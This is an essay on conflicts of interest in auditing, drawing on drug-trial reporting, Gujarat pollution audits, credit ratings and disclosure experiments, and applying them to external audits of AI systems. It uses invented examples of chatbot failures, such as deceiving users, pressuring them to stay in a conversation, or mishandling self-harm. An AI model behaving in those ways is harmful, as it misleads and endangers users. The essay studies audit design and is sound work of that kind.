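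The companies' critics had interests too. Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors about gabapentin and complained, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, that the study came from a report created for litigation. The senior researcher, Kay Dickersin, had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs, whose lawyers donated the fee to Dickersin's university. The investigators of one trial also objected. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*, Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010) wrote that they "strongly disagree" with the study's account of their primary outcome. At least one case is therefore in dispute, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss, and many of the documents are in a public archive where others can check them.

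In an AI audit, the analogous power is redaction. A developer may have good reasons to remove material from a public report, such as instructions for getting past its safeguards or details of how it trained the model. But it can also use the same right to remove embarrassing results.

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot for ten behaviours, using 100 conversations for each. The contract lets the developer decide which results the auditor may publish, and the developer approves the five best.

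| Behaviour | Failures per 100 conversations | Cleared for release? |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 1 | Yes |
| Reveals another customer's details | 1 | Yes |
| Gives instructions for making a weapon | 2 | Yes |
| Claims to be human | 2 | Yes |
| Gives a dangerous drug dose | 4 | Yes |
| Promotes the developer's products without saying so | 8 | No |
| Invents a source | 10 | No |
| Agrees with a user's delusion | 14 | No |
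| Pressures a user not to end the conversation | 22 | No |
| Responds badly to a mention of self-harm | 36 | No |

The public report gives five failure rates, which average 2 per cent. It leaves out the behaviour most likely to get someone killed, and the average across everything the auditor measured is 10 per cent. A reader who checked the published calculations would find no mistake, because all the published numbers are correct.

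The auditor would help readers a little by disclosing that it had measured ten behaviours. A reader who also knew that the developer had released only the best results could work out that each missing rate was at least 4 per cent, the highest published rate, and that the full average was therefore at least 3 per cent. But the missing rates could be as high as 100 per cent, which would make the average 51 per cent. If the developer might instead have withheld results for security reasons, the reader could no longer infer those minimums, because some of the missing results could be good.

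Publishing only the best results would bias the average even if the chatbot were equally bad at everything. Suppose its true failure rate were 10 per cent for all ten behaviours. With only 100 conversations per behaviour, some measured rates would be above 10 per cent and others below by chance. The lowest five would typically average about 8 per cent.

### Publication

The best evidence on any of these steps concerns unpublished trials. A company seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the disappointing ones. Researchers can compare those files with the published literature.

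*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared FDA records with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were missing from the journals, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative or questionable. Someone who read every published report would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94 per cent) apparently successful, compared with 51 per cent in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked 32 per cent more effective in the published trials than in the full set.

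*European Medicines Agency Policy 0070* cites work by Eyding and colleagues showing that the published data on reboxetine, another drug for depression, overstated its benefit over a placebo by up to 115 per cent and understated its harm.

Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals published all 15 positive trials and reported seven of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent) as negative, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Four drugs is a small sample, and five of the six unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone. Trial registration probably contributed to the improvement, but the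 lawsuits and bad publicity of those years may have contributed too.

One of the newer cases shows how publication can conceal a result. The company published two failed trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine in a single paper, which pooled their patients and changed the planned method of accounting for dropouts. The pooled result was statistically significant, and the abstract featured it. The paper first mentioned the two failures on the fifth page of its results. Turner and colleagues recalculated the pooled result with the planned method and found no significant effect.

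The 2008 comparison could not establish whether companies had held trials back or journals had rejected them. The gabapentin documents suggest that both can happen to the same trial. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) traces a trial of the drug for diabetic nerve pain. The trial had failed by February 2000. A senior marketing manager wrote that the marketing side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The company submitted the paper in 2002, and two journals rejected it. The results came out in 2003 in a review that combined five company trials and concluded that gabapentin worked.

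Other trials were published, but late. In March 2003 the company had an internal report on one unsuccessful trial, but the full results did not appear until August 2008. A five-year delay may help a company whose patent is about to expire nearly as much as suppression would.

### What the contracts allow

A company can withhold the results of a trial run by its own staff without permission, but it needs a contractual right to interfere when outside academics do the work. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, approved by ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned publication agreements, and in 393 of those (86 per cent) the company could veto a paper or at least review it before submission.

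Kasenda and colleagues counted rights to review and rights to veto together because the wording was often too ambiguous to separate them, although a right to review is much weaker. They cite a smaller Danish study by Gøtzsche and colleagues, which found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of 88 trials. Sponsors don't necessarily use such rights. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, 60 per cent of industry-sponsored trials led to a full journal article, as did 60 per cent of the trials that academics sponsored with some help from industry. These equal rates don't suggest widespread blocking, although sponsors could still have favoured the publication of good results.

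Readers of the resulting papers would usually not have known about these rights. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 published trials to an agreement in the protocol, and 197 of the papers did not mention the agreement. In 25 papers, the authors suggested they were free to publish as they wished, but the protocols for 18 of those trials documented restrictions.

Contracts rarely become public. *Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examines five of Coca-Cola's research agreements with North American universities, obtained after a campaign group sent 129 freedom of information requests and received 87,013 pages. Coca-Cola had publicly said that it had no right to prevent the publication of research it funded. The agreements mostly supported this, because none gave it a general veto over unwelcome findings. But it could comment on drafts, and under at least one agreement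 it could redact information that counted as confidential, including information about its products and public relations plans. It could also delay a paper for up to 120 days to protect its commercial interests.

The most worrying clauses let Coca-Cola end some studies without giving a reason, in one case with 15 days' notice. Under another agreement, the researchers would have had to stop work and hand over all their data and unfinished material if the study was terminated. Steele and colleagues found no evidence that the company had used these powers to bury a result. They argue that researchers may still become cautious if they know their study could end at any time. That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from five contracts.

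Researchers may have more bargaining power than they think. Coca-Cola's draft agreement with the University of Toronto would have let the company "review and approve (or reject)" any communication about the grant. The researcher, John Sievenpiper, objected that this was very restrictive for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and the company agreed to replace the clause with a mutual duty to consult in good faith. Sievenpiper already had a relationship with the company, so a newcomer might not have done as well.

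The analogous questions for an AI auditor are whether it may publish without permission, how long the developer can make it wait, and what happens to its data if the developer ends the contract. Delay would probably matter more than in nutrition, because a developer could replace the audited model within 120 days and then dismiss the report as out of date, while a finding about sugary drinks would still be useful. An auditor working through the developer's own systems may also be unable to keep a copy of its evidence.

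### The wording of the conclusion

Many readers read no further than the abstract of a paper or the summary of an audit, so a sponsor can gain a lot by influencing only those few paragraphs. The Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies, and the gabapentin documents show how this can happen.

Vedula and colleagues found spin in the publications of eight of the 12 gabapentin trials. Some reports emphasised a favourable secondary outcome after the primary one had failed. Others explained away disappointing results at length, and one concluded from a study with no control group that the drug worked. In the clearest case, staff exchanged emails under the subject line "spinning Serpell", after the trial's lead investigator. They discussed how to present a comparison of five studies, two of which looked bad, and one staff member asked how to "make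 it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

Apart from the emails, the evidence of spin depends partly on subjective judgment. A long explanation of a failed trial may be an excuse or the researchers' honest view. Vedula and colleagues had no comparison group of trials without industry funding, and they acknowledge that biased reporting also occurs in non-profit research.

It also matters who writes the first draft. A medical writing company prepared lists of "key messages" for gabapentin papers, apparently based on a guide to the drug's branding, and a company committee reviewed manuscripts to keep them consistent with those messages. At least two of the published papers did not acknowledge the professional writers who had worked on them. Company involvement is often open, however. Kasenda and colleagues found that 260 of 388 papers had at least one industry employee as an author.

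The analogous step in an AI audit is the developer drafting, editing or commenting on the summary before publication. Some of this is useful, because the developer may spot a factual error. But small changes in wording can alter what a reader takes away. For example, "The model deceived users in 3 per cent of tests" might become "the model was honest in the great majority of tests", which is equally true.

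The phrase "no evidence of" deserves particular suspicion because it can describe the result of a weak test or a strong one. Suppose an auditor holds 50 test conversations with a chatbot, sees no deception, and reports no evidence that the chatbot deceives users. If the chatbot deceived people in 5 per cent of conversations, the auditor would still see no deception in 50 conversations about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). With 500 conversations, the auditor would almost certainly see some. A developer can hide this difference from readers of the summary by persuading the auditor to leave out the number of conversations.

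## What happens when the audited firm picks and pays its auditor?

Researchers who compare drug trials seldom know how well a drug really works, so they can only compare reported results with each other. Pollution is easier to study because someone can go back to the same chimney and measure it again. Economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they also randomized how plants got their auditors and who paid them. Their experiment is the best evidence on the client-pays arrangement, in which the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor. Studies of bond ratings and factory inspections mostly found smaller effects in the same direction, and the evidence on financial audits is mixed.

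### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The system was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

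*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the existing system and changed the rules for the other 233. Each of these plants had to use an auditor assigned at random, who was paid a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool rather than by the plant. Engineering colleges also made unannounced back-checks, independently repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings,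 usually within a couple of weeks.

The fourth change, pay for accuracy, began in the second year. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter earned $700. The average stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The most striking results were for airborne particles from boiler chimneys. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but when the colleges measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent did. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

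The cluster just below the limit appeared in the auditors' readings but not in the back-checks. It would have appeared in both if plants were spending just enough on filters to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors therefore seem to have often written down a safe number without measuring anything, even when an honest reading would have pleased the client.

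Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of readings in the back-checks were within the limits, while auditors under the old system reported about 85 per cent, so about 29 of every 100 readings were false reports of compliance. For plants under the new system, the gap was about 5 percentage points, a reduction of roughly 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new system placing 39 per cent of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

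Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system than at those in the old one, so more honest firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely imposed its harshest penalties on plants slightly over a limit, but imposed them more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants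 under the old system also account for part of the average reduction. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

Accurate reports reduced pollution because a regulator was prepared to act on them. If nobody penalises a company for bad audit results, there is less reason to expect its behaviour to change.

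### When does shading a report pay?

Suppose an auditor is deciding whether to shade a report, which means making the findings look better than they are. Ignoring conscience, the auditor gains by shading if

L > c × P

L is the profit the auditor expects to lose by being candid, c is the chance of being caught shading its findings, and P is the penalty if caught, including fines, lawsuits and lost business.

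In an invented example, an auditor finds that a chatbot has failed a safety test. The auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from the developer and hopes to keep the work for three more years, worth $600,000. An honest report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, for an expected loss of $300,000. Other developers would hear about the report and avoid a strict auditor, which would cost the auditor another $300,000. The total loss, L, is therefore $600,000. If a dishonest report carries a 2 per cent chance of being caught and paying a $2.5 million penalty, the expected penalty is only $50,000.

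Back-checks raise the chance of being caught, while assignment removes the developer's power to take its business elsewhere. If back-checks raised the chance to 20 per cent, the four possible arrangements would look like this:

| Arrangement | Profit lost by candour | Expected penalty for shading | Better choice for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no back-checks | $600,000 | $50,000 | Shade, by $550,000 |
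| Developer chooses, back-checks | $600,000 | $500,000 | Shade, by $100,000 |
| Assigned auditor, no back-checks | $0 | $50,000 | Be candid, by $50,000 |
| Assigned auditor, back-checks | $0 | $500,000 | Be candid, by $500,000 |

In this example, back-checks alone are not enough, because a reputation for leniency is still worth more to the auditor than the expected penalty. They would be enough if the penalty were $4 million. Assignment alone makes candour slightly more profitable than leniency, but the developer could reverse that with a secret payment of a little over $50,000. If assignment were combined with back-checks, the bribe would have to exceed $500,000.

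Assigning the auditor reduces L to zero only if the auditor has nothing else to lose by annoying the developer. An assigned auditor that also hopes to sell the developer consulting, or needs its cooperation for other research, still has a reason to be lenient. Proposals to assign AI auditors would also have to address those ties.

If the fee does not cover the cost of the work, the auditor gains by skipping measurements, whatever the client wants. Raising the fee without checking the work could also fail, because the auditor could keep the extra money and do no more work. Duflo and colleagues therefore argue that the parts of their reform depended on each other.

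Laboratory experiments suggest that auditors can also come to share a client's view without realising it, so calculation does not explain all of their bias. The inequality still helps to compare arrangements because it shows what each safeguard changes.

Back-checks would be harder to run on AI systems than on chimneys. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, using the same standard procedures. Because test questions vary and models change, a fair back-check of an AI audit would need a saved copy of the audited version and the first auditor's exact method. It would still miss any bias in the first auditor's choice of questions.

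### Which of the changes mattered?

The Gujarat experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once: its auditor was assigned, received a fixed fee from the pool and could be back-checked. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while reports in the old system barely changed. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it began at all the plants in the new system at once, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently been through one reported more accurately even at plants in the old system, perhaps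 because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors received about $420 more per audit under the new system, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost about $520 more than not doing it.

Italy changed how auditors were assigned without making the other changes tested in Gujarat. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversaw their town's budget. In 2011 the national government replaced that choice with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with those still waiting. Under randomly assigned auditors, towns' debt repayments rose by 9 per cent and their net budget surpluses by 8 per cent. Towns did this by collecting more property tax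 rather than cutting spending.

The reform also ended the practice of reappointing auditors who had pleased the mayor. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57 per cent to 1 per cent. The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and so could still hope for reappointment, than where the auditor was in a second. This is only suggestive, but it fits the inequality well, because an auditor with no prospect of being rehired has less to lose by being candid.

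Vannutelli measured what the towns did, not whether the auditors' reports were accurate, so the result is not directly comparable with the fall in false reports in Gujarat. Italian auditors also advise the towns they monitor. The random draw changed who the auditors were as well as their incentives, and in small towns much of the effect came from auditors who were new to the work. In another version of the abstract, Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having auditors who know the subject. A random draw among AI auditors could similarly assign a difficult model to a team that has never tested anything like it.

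### What India and Italy did next

Gujarat adopted part of the reform. 3ie, a funder of evaluation research that supported the experiment, reports that the regulator's revised audit scheme of January 2015 cited the findings. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes new guidelines that require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. Duflo and colleagues, whose measurements covered only two years, had warned that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

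India's national rules of 2025 are less complete. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they provide for selecting auditors at random and bar those with personal or financial ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines allow fees below the cost of the work, even randomly assigned auditors will have a reason to skip some of it.

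In Italy, large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees in December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government. Audited bodies evidently value the right to choose their auditor and may keep trying to regain it if they lose it.

### Bond ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid the rating agencies, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970. Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. In the years between, the same bond often had a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

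*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category (A to AA is one category), and the difference disappeared. The study used Moody's ratings of the same bonds as the benchmark, so a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change.

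That increase would have reduced a borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect is modest, but every issuer had a reason to want it. Jiang and colleagues also found that ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in higher fees or those with lower credit quality. If S&P had just decided it had been too strict, there would be no obvious reason for the increase to depend on fees.

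However, the comparison has no equivalent of a back-check. It shows that S&P became more generous when issuers paid, but not that its earlier ratings were right, because the Moody's ratings used as the benchmark could also have been wrong.

A rival paid by investors can put pressure on a rating agency paid by issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, studied how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, a smaller investor-paid agency, began rating the same companies. The data cover 588 companies between 1999 and 2011. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the paper, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Share prices also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information.

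S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Egan-Jones therefore acted somewhat like a back-check, because a generous rating was more likely to embarrass S&P with a stricter one beside it. The digest contrasts these results with earlier research on Fitch, another agency paid by issuers. After Fitch entered the market, the established agencies' ratings became less informative and friendlier to issuers, because issuers had another agency to turn to. More AI auditors could similarly make each one more lenient if developers choose among them, or stricter if someone else pays some of them to examine the same systems.

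*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) finds that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings are consistently better. It compares Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies paid by issuers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. This does not contradict Xia, since pressure from Egan-Jones may partly explain why S&P does well where both agencies rate the same company. But it does show that who pays is only one influence on quality, and that an independent rater with fewer resources can still be worse.

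Investors can also want flattering ratings. Some, such as insurers, must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high yield also has a high rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An auditor paid by the users of its reports is independent of the audited company, but not necessarily of the users. Companies that buy AI products, for instance, might prefer a clean report that protects them from blame.

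Investors may benefit from a rating without paying for it, so too few may be willing to pay. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show how this free-riding can prevent investor-paid agencies from taking over the market, even if their ratings are more accurate. Public reports on AI safety would have the same problem, because everyone could read them without paying.

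### Factory inspections for global brands

Clothing and electronics brands commonly require their suppliers to follow rules on child labour, working hours, wages and safety, and private auditors visit the factories to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

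Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations than when the brand paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so the result does not simply reflect better factories paying for their own audits.

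Nobody assigned the payer at random, and Short and colleagues included who paid mainly as a control variable. A factory might have paid in the years when it was in better shape, though their interviews suggest otherwise, because brands nearly always decided who would pay and apparently did not base the decision on a factory's record. This study also had no back-checks, so the violations that auditors seem to have missed might not have existed.

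The 8 per cent difference is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat, perhaps partly because most of these factories paid their auditor but didn't pick it. The brand usually decided which factories to audit, and the auditing company needed to keep the brand happy too. Gujarat's plants could look for a lenient auditor and hire it. If this explanation is right, stopping audited companies from choosing their auditor may do more good than stopping them from paying it, but no one has tested the two changes separately in the same market.

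Auditors also recorded 4 per cent fewer violations when at least one member of the team had inspected the factory before. They may have grown friendly with the managers, or kept looking for the same problems as last time. Other factors mattered about as much as who paid. All-female teams recorded roughly 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations. Changing who pays for an audit would not compensate for poor training.

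### Reputation and lawsuits

Audit firms have long argued that they have good reason not to be lenient, because a firm caught approving false accounts could lose its clients and face enormous lawsuits. By this argument, P in the inequality is so large that even a small chance of being caught is enough to keep auditors honest.

The main evidence for this view concerns going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. Companies dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and customers. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether consulting income, like Arthur Andersen's from Enron, makes auditors more lenient. They found no significant link between an auditor's propensity to issue a warning and its consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. Their explanation is that the risks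 of lost reputation and litigation outweigh the benefits of pleasing a client.

By contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that, among financially distressed Australian companies, those paying their auditor more for non-audit services were less likely to receive a going-concern warning. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that earlier studies may have found no effect because their measures of audit quality were too weak to detect one. Going-concern warnings are a blunt measure, since an auditor can help a client in many smaller ways than by withholding one.

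Auditors also have unusually strong reasons to be careful when deciding whether to warn that a company may not survive. A company close to bankruptcy may not be around to pay many more fees, so L is small. If it does collapse, the failure will be public, and investors who lost money will look for someone to sue. The same auditor might be more accommodating towards a healthy client over a question that nobody is likely to reopen.

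A more basic limitation is that DeFond and colleagues compared companies paying larger and smaller fees, whereas the Gujarat experiment compared two ways of choosing and paying auditors. If every auditor is somewhat lenient because its clients can replace it, comparing fees within that system will not reveal the leniency. The finding is good evidence that higher fees don't always buy a softer report, but much weaker evidence that the client-pays arrangement is harmless.

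Reputation can also reward leniency. Regulators and investors may value a strict auditor, but in a client-pays market the company hires the auditor and may prefer a lenient one. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but this was not enough to make most reports reliable. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large audit firms, but note that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without regulators.

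For AI auditors, the effect of reputation probably depends on the type of failure. If a model helps someone carry out a widely reported attack a month after an auditor declared it safe, journalists will find the audit report. If a chatbot encourages thousands of users' delusions, few of them will know about the audit, and fewer still could prove in court that a more honest audit would have protected them. Developers and auditors can probably foresee this difference, so reputation and lawsuits are likely to do least to keep audits honest about common harms that happen in private.

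## Does disclosing a conflict of interest correct for it?

Disclosing a conflict of interest usually doesn't correct for it. Readers learn from a disclosure that a judgement may be biased, but not by how much, and in some experiments disclosure made the advice worse. Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict, because many would rather give up the conflict than admit to it. An AI auditor can avoid some conflicts by turning down a fee or selling its shares, but it can't easily turn down access to the system it is supposed to test.

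### Bias without dishonesty

A conflict of interest influences what many professionals believe, so they never knowingly weigh the profit from slanting a report against the risk of being caught. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice that a conflict has compromised them.

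Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. The cases were invented, so no auditor stood to keep a client by approving. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

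A second experiment tested whether people could set a role aside when they were paid to be accurate. In groups of four, a buyer, a seller and an agent for each negotiated the sale of an invented company. All four read the same information. The agents advised their own side and also privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of experts.

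The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Neither group gained anything by slanting a figure that only the experimenter would see, so they probably believed their answers. They also underestimated how much their roles had affected them. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

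Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their side got a better price, and others could hope for future business from the person they advised. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

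The agents had openly taken one side before making their private judgement, which an auditor is not supposed to do. Their position is more like that of an AI evaluator that helps a developer design its safeguards and then assesses how well they work. The $3 reward for accuracy was also small. The first experiment is closer to a real audit, and its effect was smaller.

In Gujarat, by contrast, paying auditors for accuracy seemed to help, probably because they could earn the bonus by measuring the chimney's emissions. The agents had no instrument to measure a company's value. AI audits involve both kinds of task. An accuracy bonus could encourage an auditor to count a chatbot's failures properly, but would probably do less to improve a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

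### Advice after disclosure

If conflicted people can't correct their own judgement, disclosure doesn't reliably let their readers do it for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people who know about an adviser's conflict generally don't discount the advice enough. They also found that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may exaggerate more, because they feel they have given fair warning and because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

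*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reproduced the effect with 97 pairs of people, each made up of an adviser and an estimator. The adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled in. The estimator saw only nine of the dots, received the adviser's recommendation and had to estimate how many dots in the whole grid were filled in. The estimator won $5 for coming within 10 dots of the right number. The adviser won $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. The researchers randomly chose which advisers had to reveal how they were paid.

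| Average result | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, in dots above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Listener's estimate, in dots above the true number | 14 | 100 |
| Listener's trust in the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Disclosure tripled the exaggeration in the advice. Listeners trusted the advice less but did not act on their distrust. Without disclosure, their estimates were on average 15 dots below the advice. With disclosure, their estimates were slightly above the advice, even though the right answer was about 92 dots below it. Having seen only nine dots, listeners may have felt they had nothing better to go on. Someone reading an AI audit based on confidential records is in a similar position, because they cannot see the records themselves.

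Other laboratory studies are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these positive results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. If an auditor sincerely believes a generous conclusion, a reader looking for signs of deliberate lying will not find any.

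Deck and Tracy suggest in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In their study, the clients were the people receiving the advice, which was about the value of jars of coins. But when a developer hires an AI auditor, the client is the company being audited, so competition for clients may reward leniency.

### Readers who discount good work

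Readers can also react too strongly to disclosure. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues asked American doctors to judge summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary disclosed funding from a drug company, disclosed public funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or had no funding statement.

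The doctors distinguished the stronger trials from the weaker ones. But compared with no funding statement, naming a drug company as the funder reduced the odds of a higher rating for rigour by 37 per cent, for confidence in the results by 29 per cent, and for willingness to prescribe the drug by 32 per cent. The effect was similar whether or not the trial was rigorous.

Some scepticism about the rigorous trials was reasonable, since a company can use sound methods and still choose a question that favours its product or leave other trials unpublished. But if readers discount company-funded trials equally regardless of quality, companies have less reason to pay for good research. If readers treated AI audits the same way, a developer that paid for a demanding audit and let the auditor publish everything would lose as much credibility as one that paid for an easy audit.

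Both the doctors and the people estimating dots had difficulty because a statement of who paid doesn't show how large a correction to make. An audit report could help more by disclosing facts that bear on the size of the bias, such as who chose the tests and which results are missing.

### When people can refuse the conflict

Sah and Loewenstein then changed the dots experiment to let advisers choose how they were paid. An adviser who refused the conflict earned $5 if the listener's estimate was accurate. One who accepted it earned $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high.

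The share of advisers who accepted a conflict of interest was 63 per cent when they did not have to disclose their choice and 33 per cent when they did. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of listeners who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 per cent. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less, averaging $1.79 against $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

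In a further experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted a conflict of interest from 39 to 16 per cent. Voluntary disclosure reduced it to about 24 per cent, but the researchers told listeners whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. Readers of an audit report may not notice that a conflict statement is missing, so a mandatory statement is safer.

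In the further experiment, disclosure helped by reducing the number of advisers who accepted the conflict. It did little to correct the advice of those who did accept it. They exaggerated by about 144 dots without disclosure and 146 with it.

A duty to disclose could therefore be useful where an AI auditor can choose to avoid the conflict. An auditor can decline a developer's fee, sell shares or turn down a job, and may do so to avoid publicly admitting the conflict. It has much less choice about access, because it can't do some audits without depending on the developer for logs and unreleased models. In that respect, it is closer to the advisers who could not avoid their conflict, and who exaggerated more after disclosing it.

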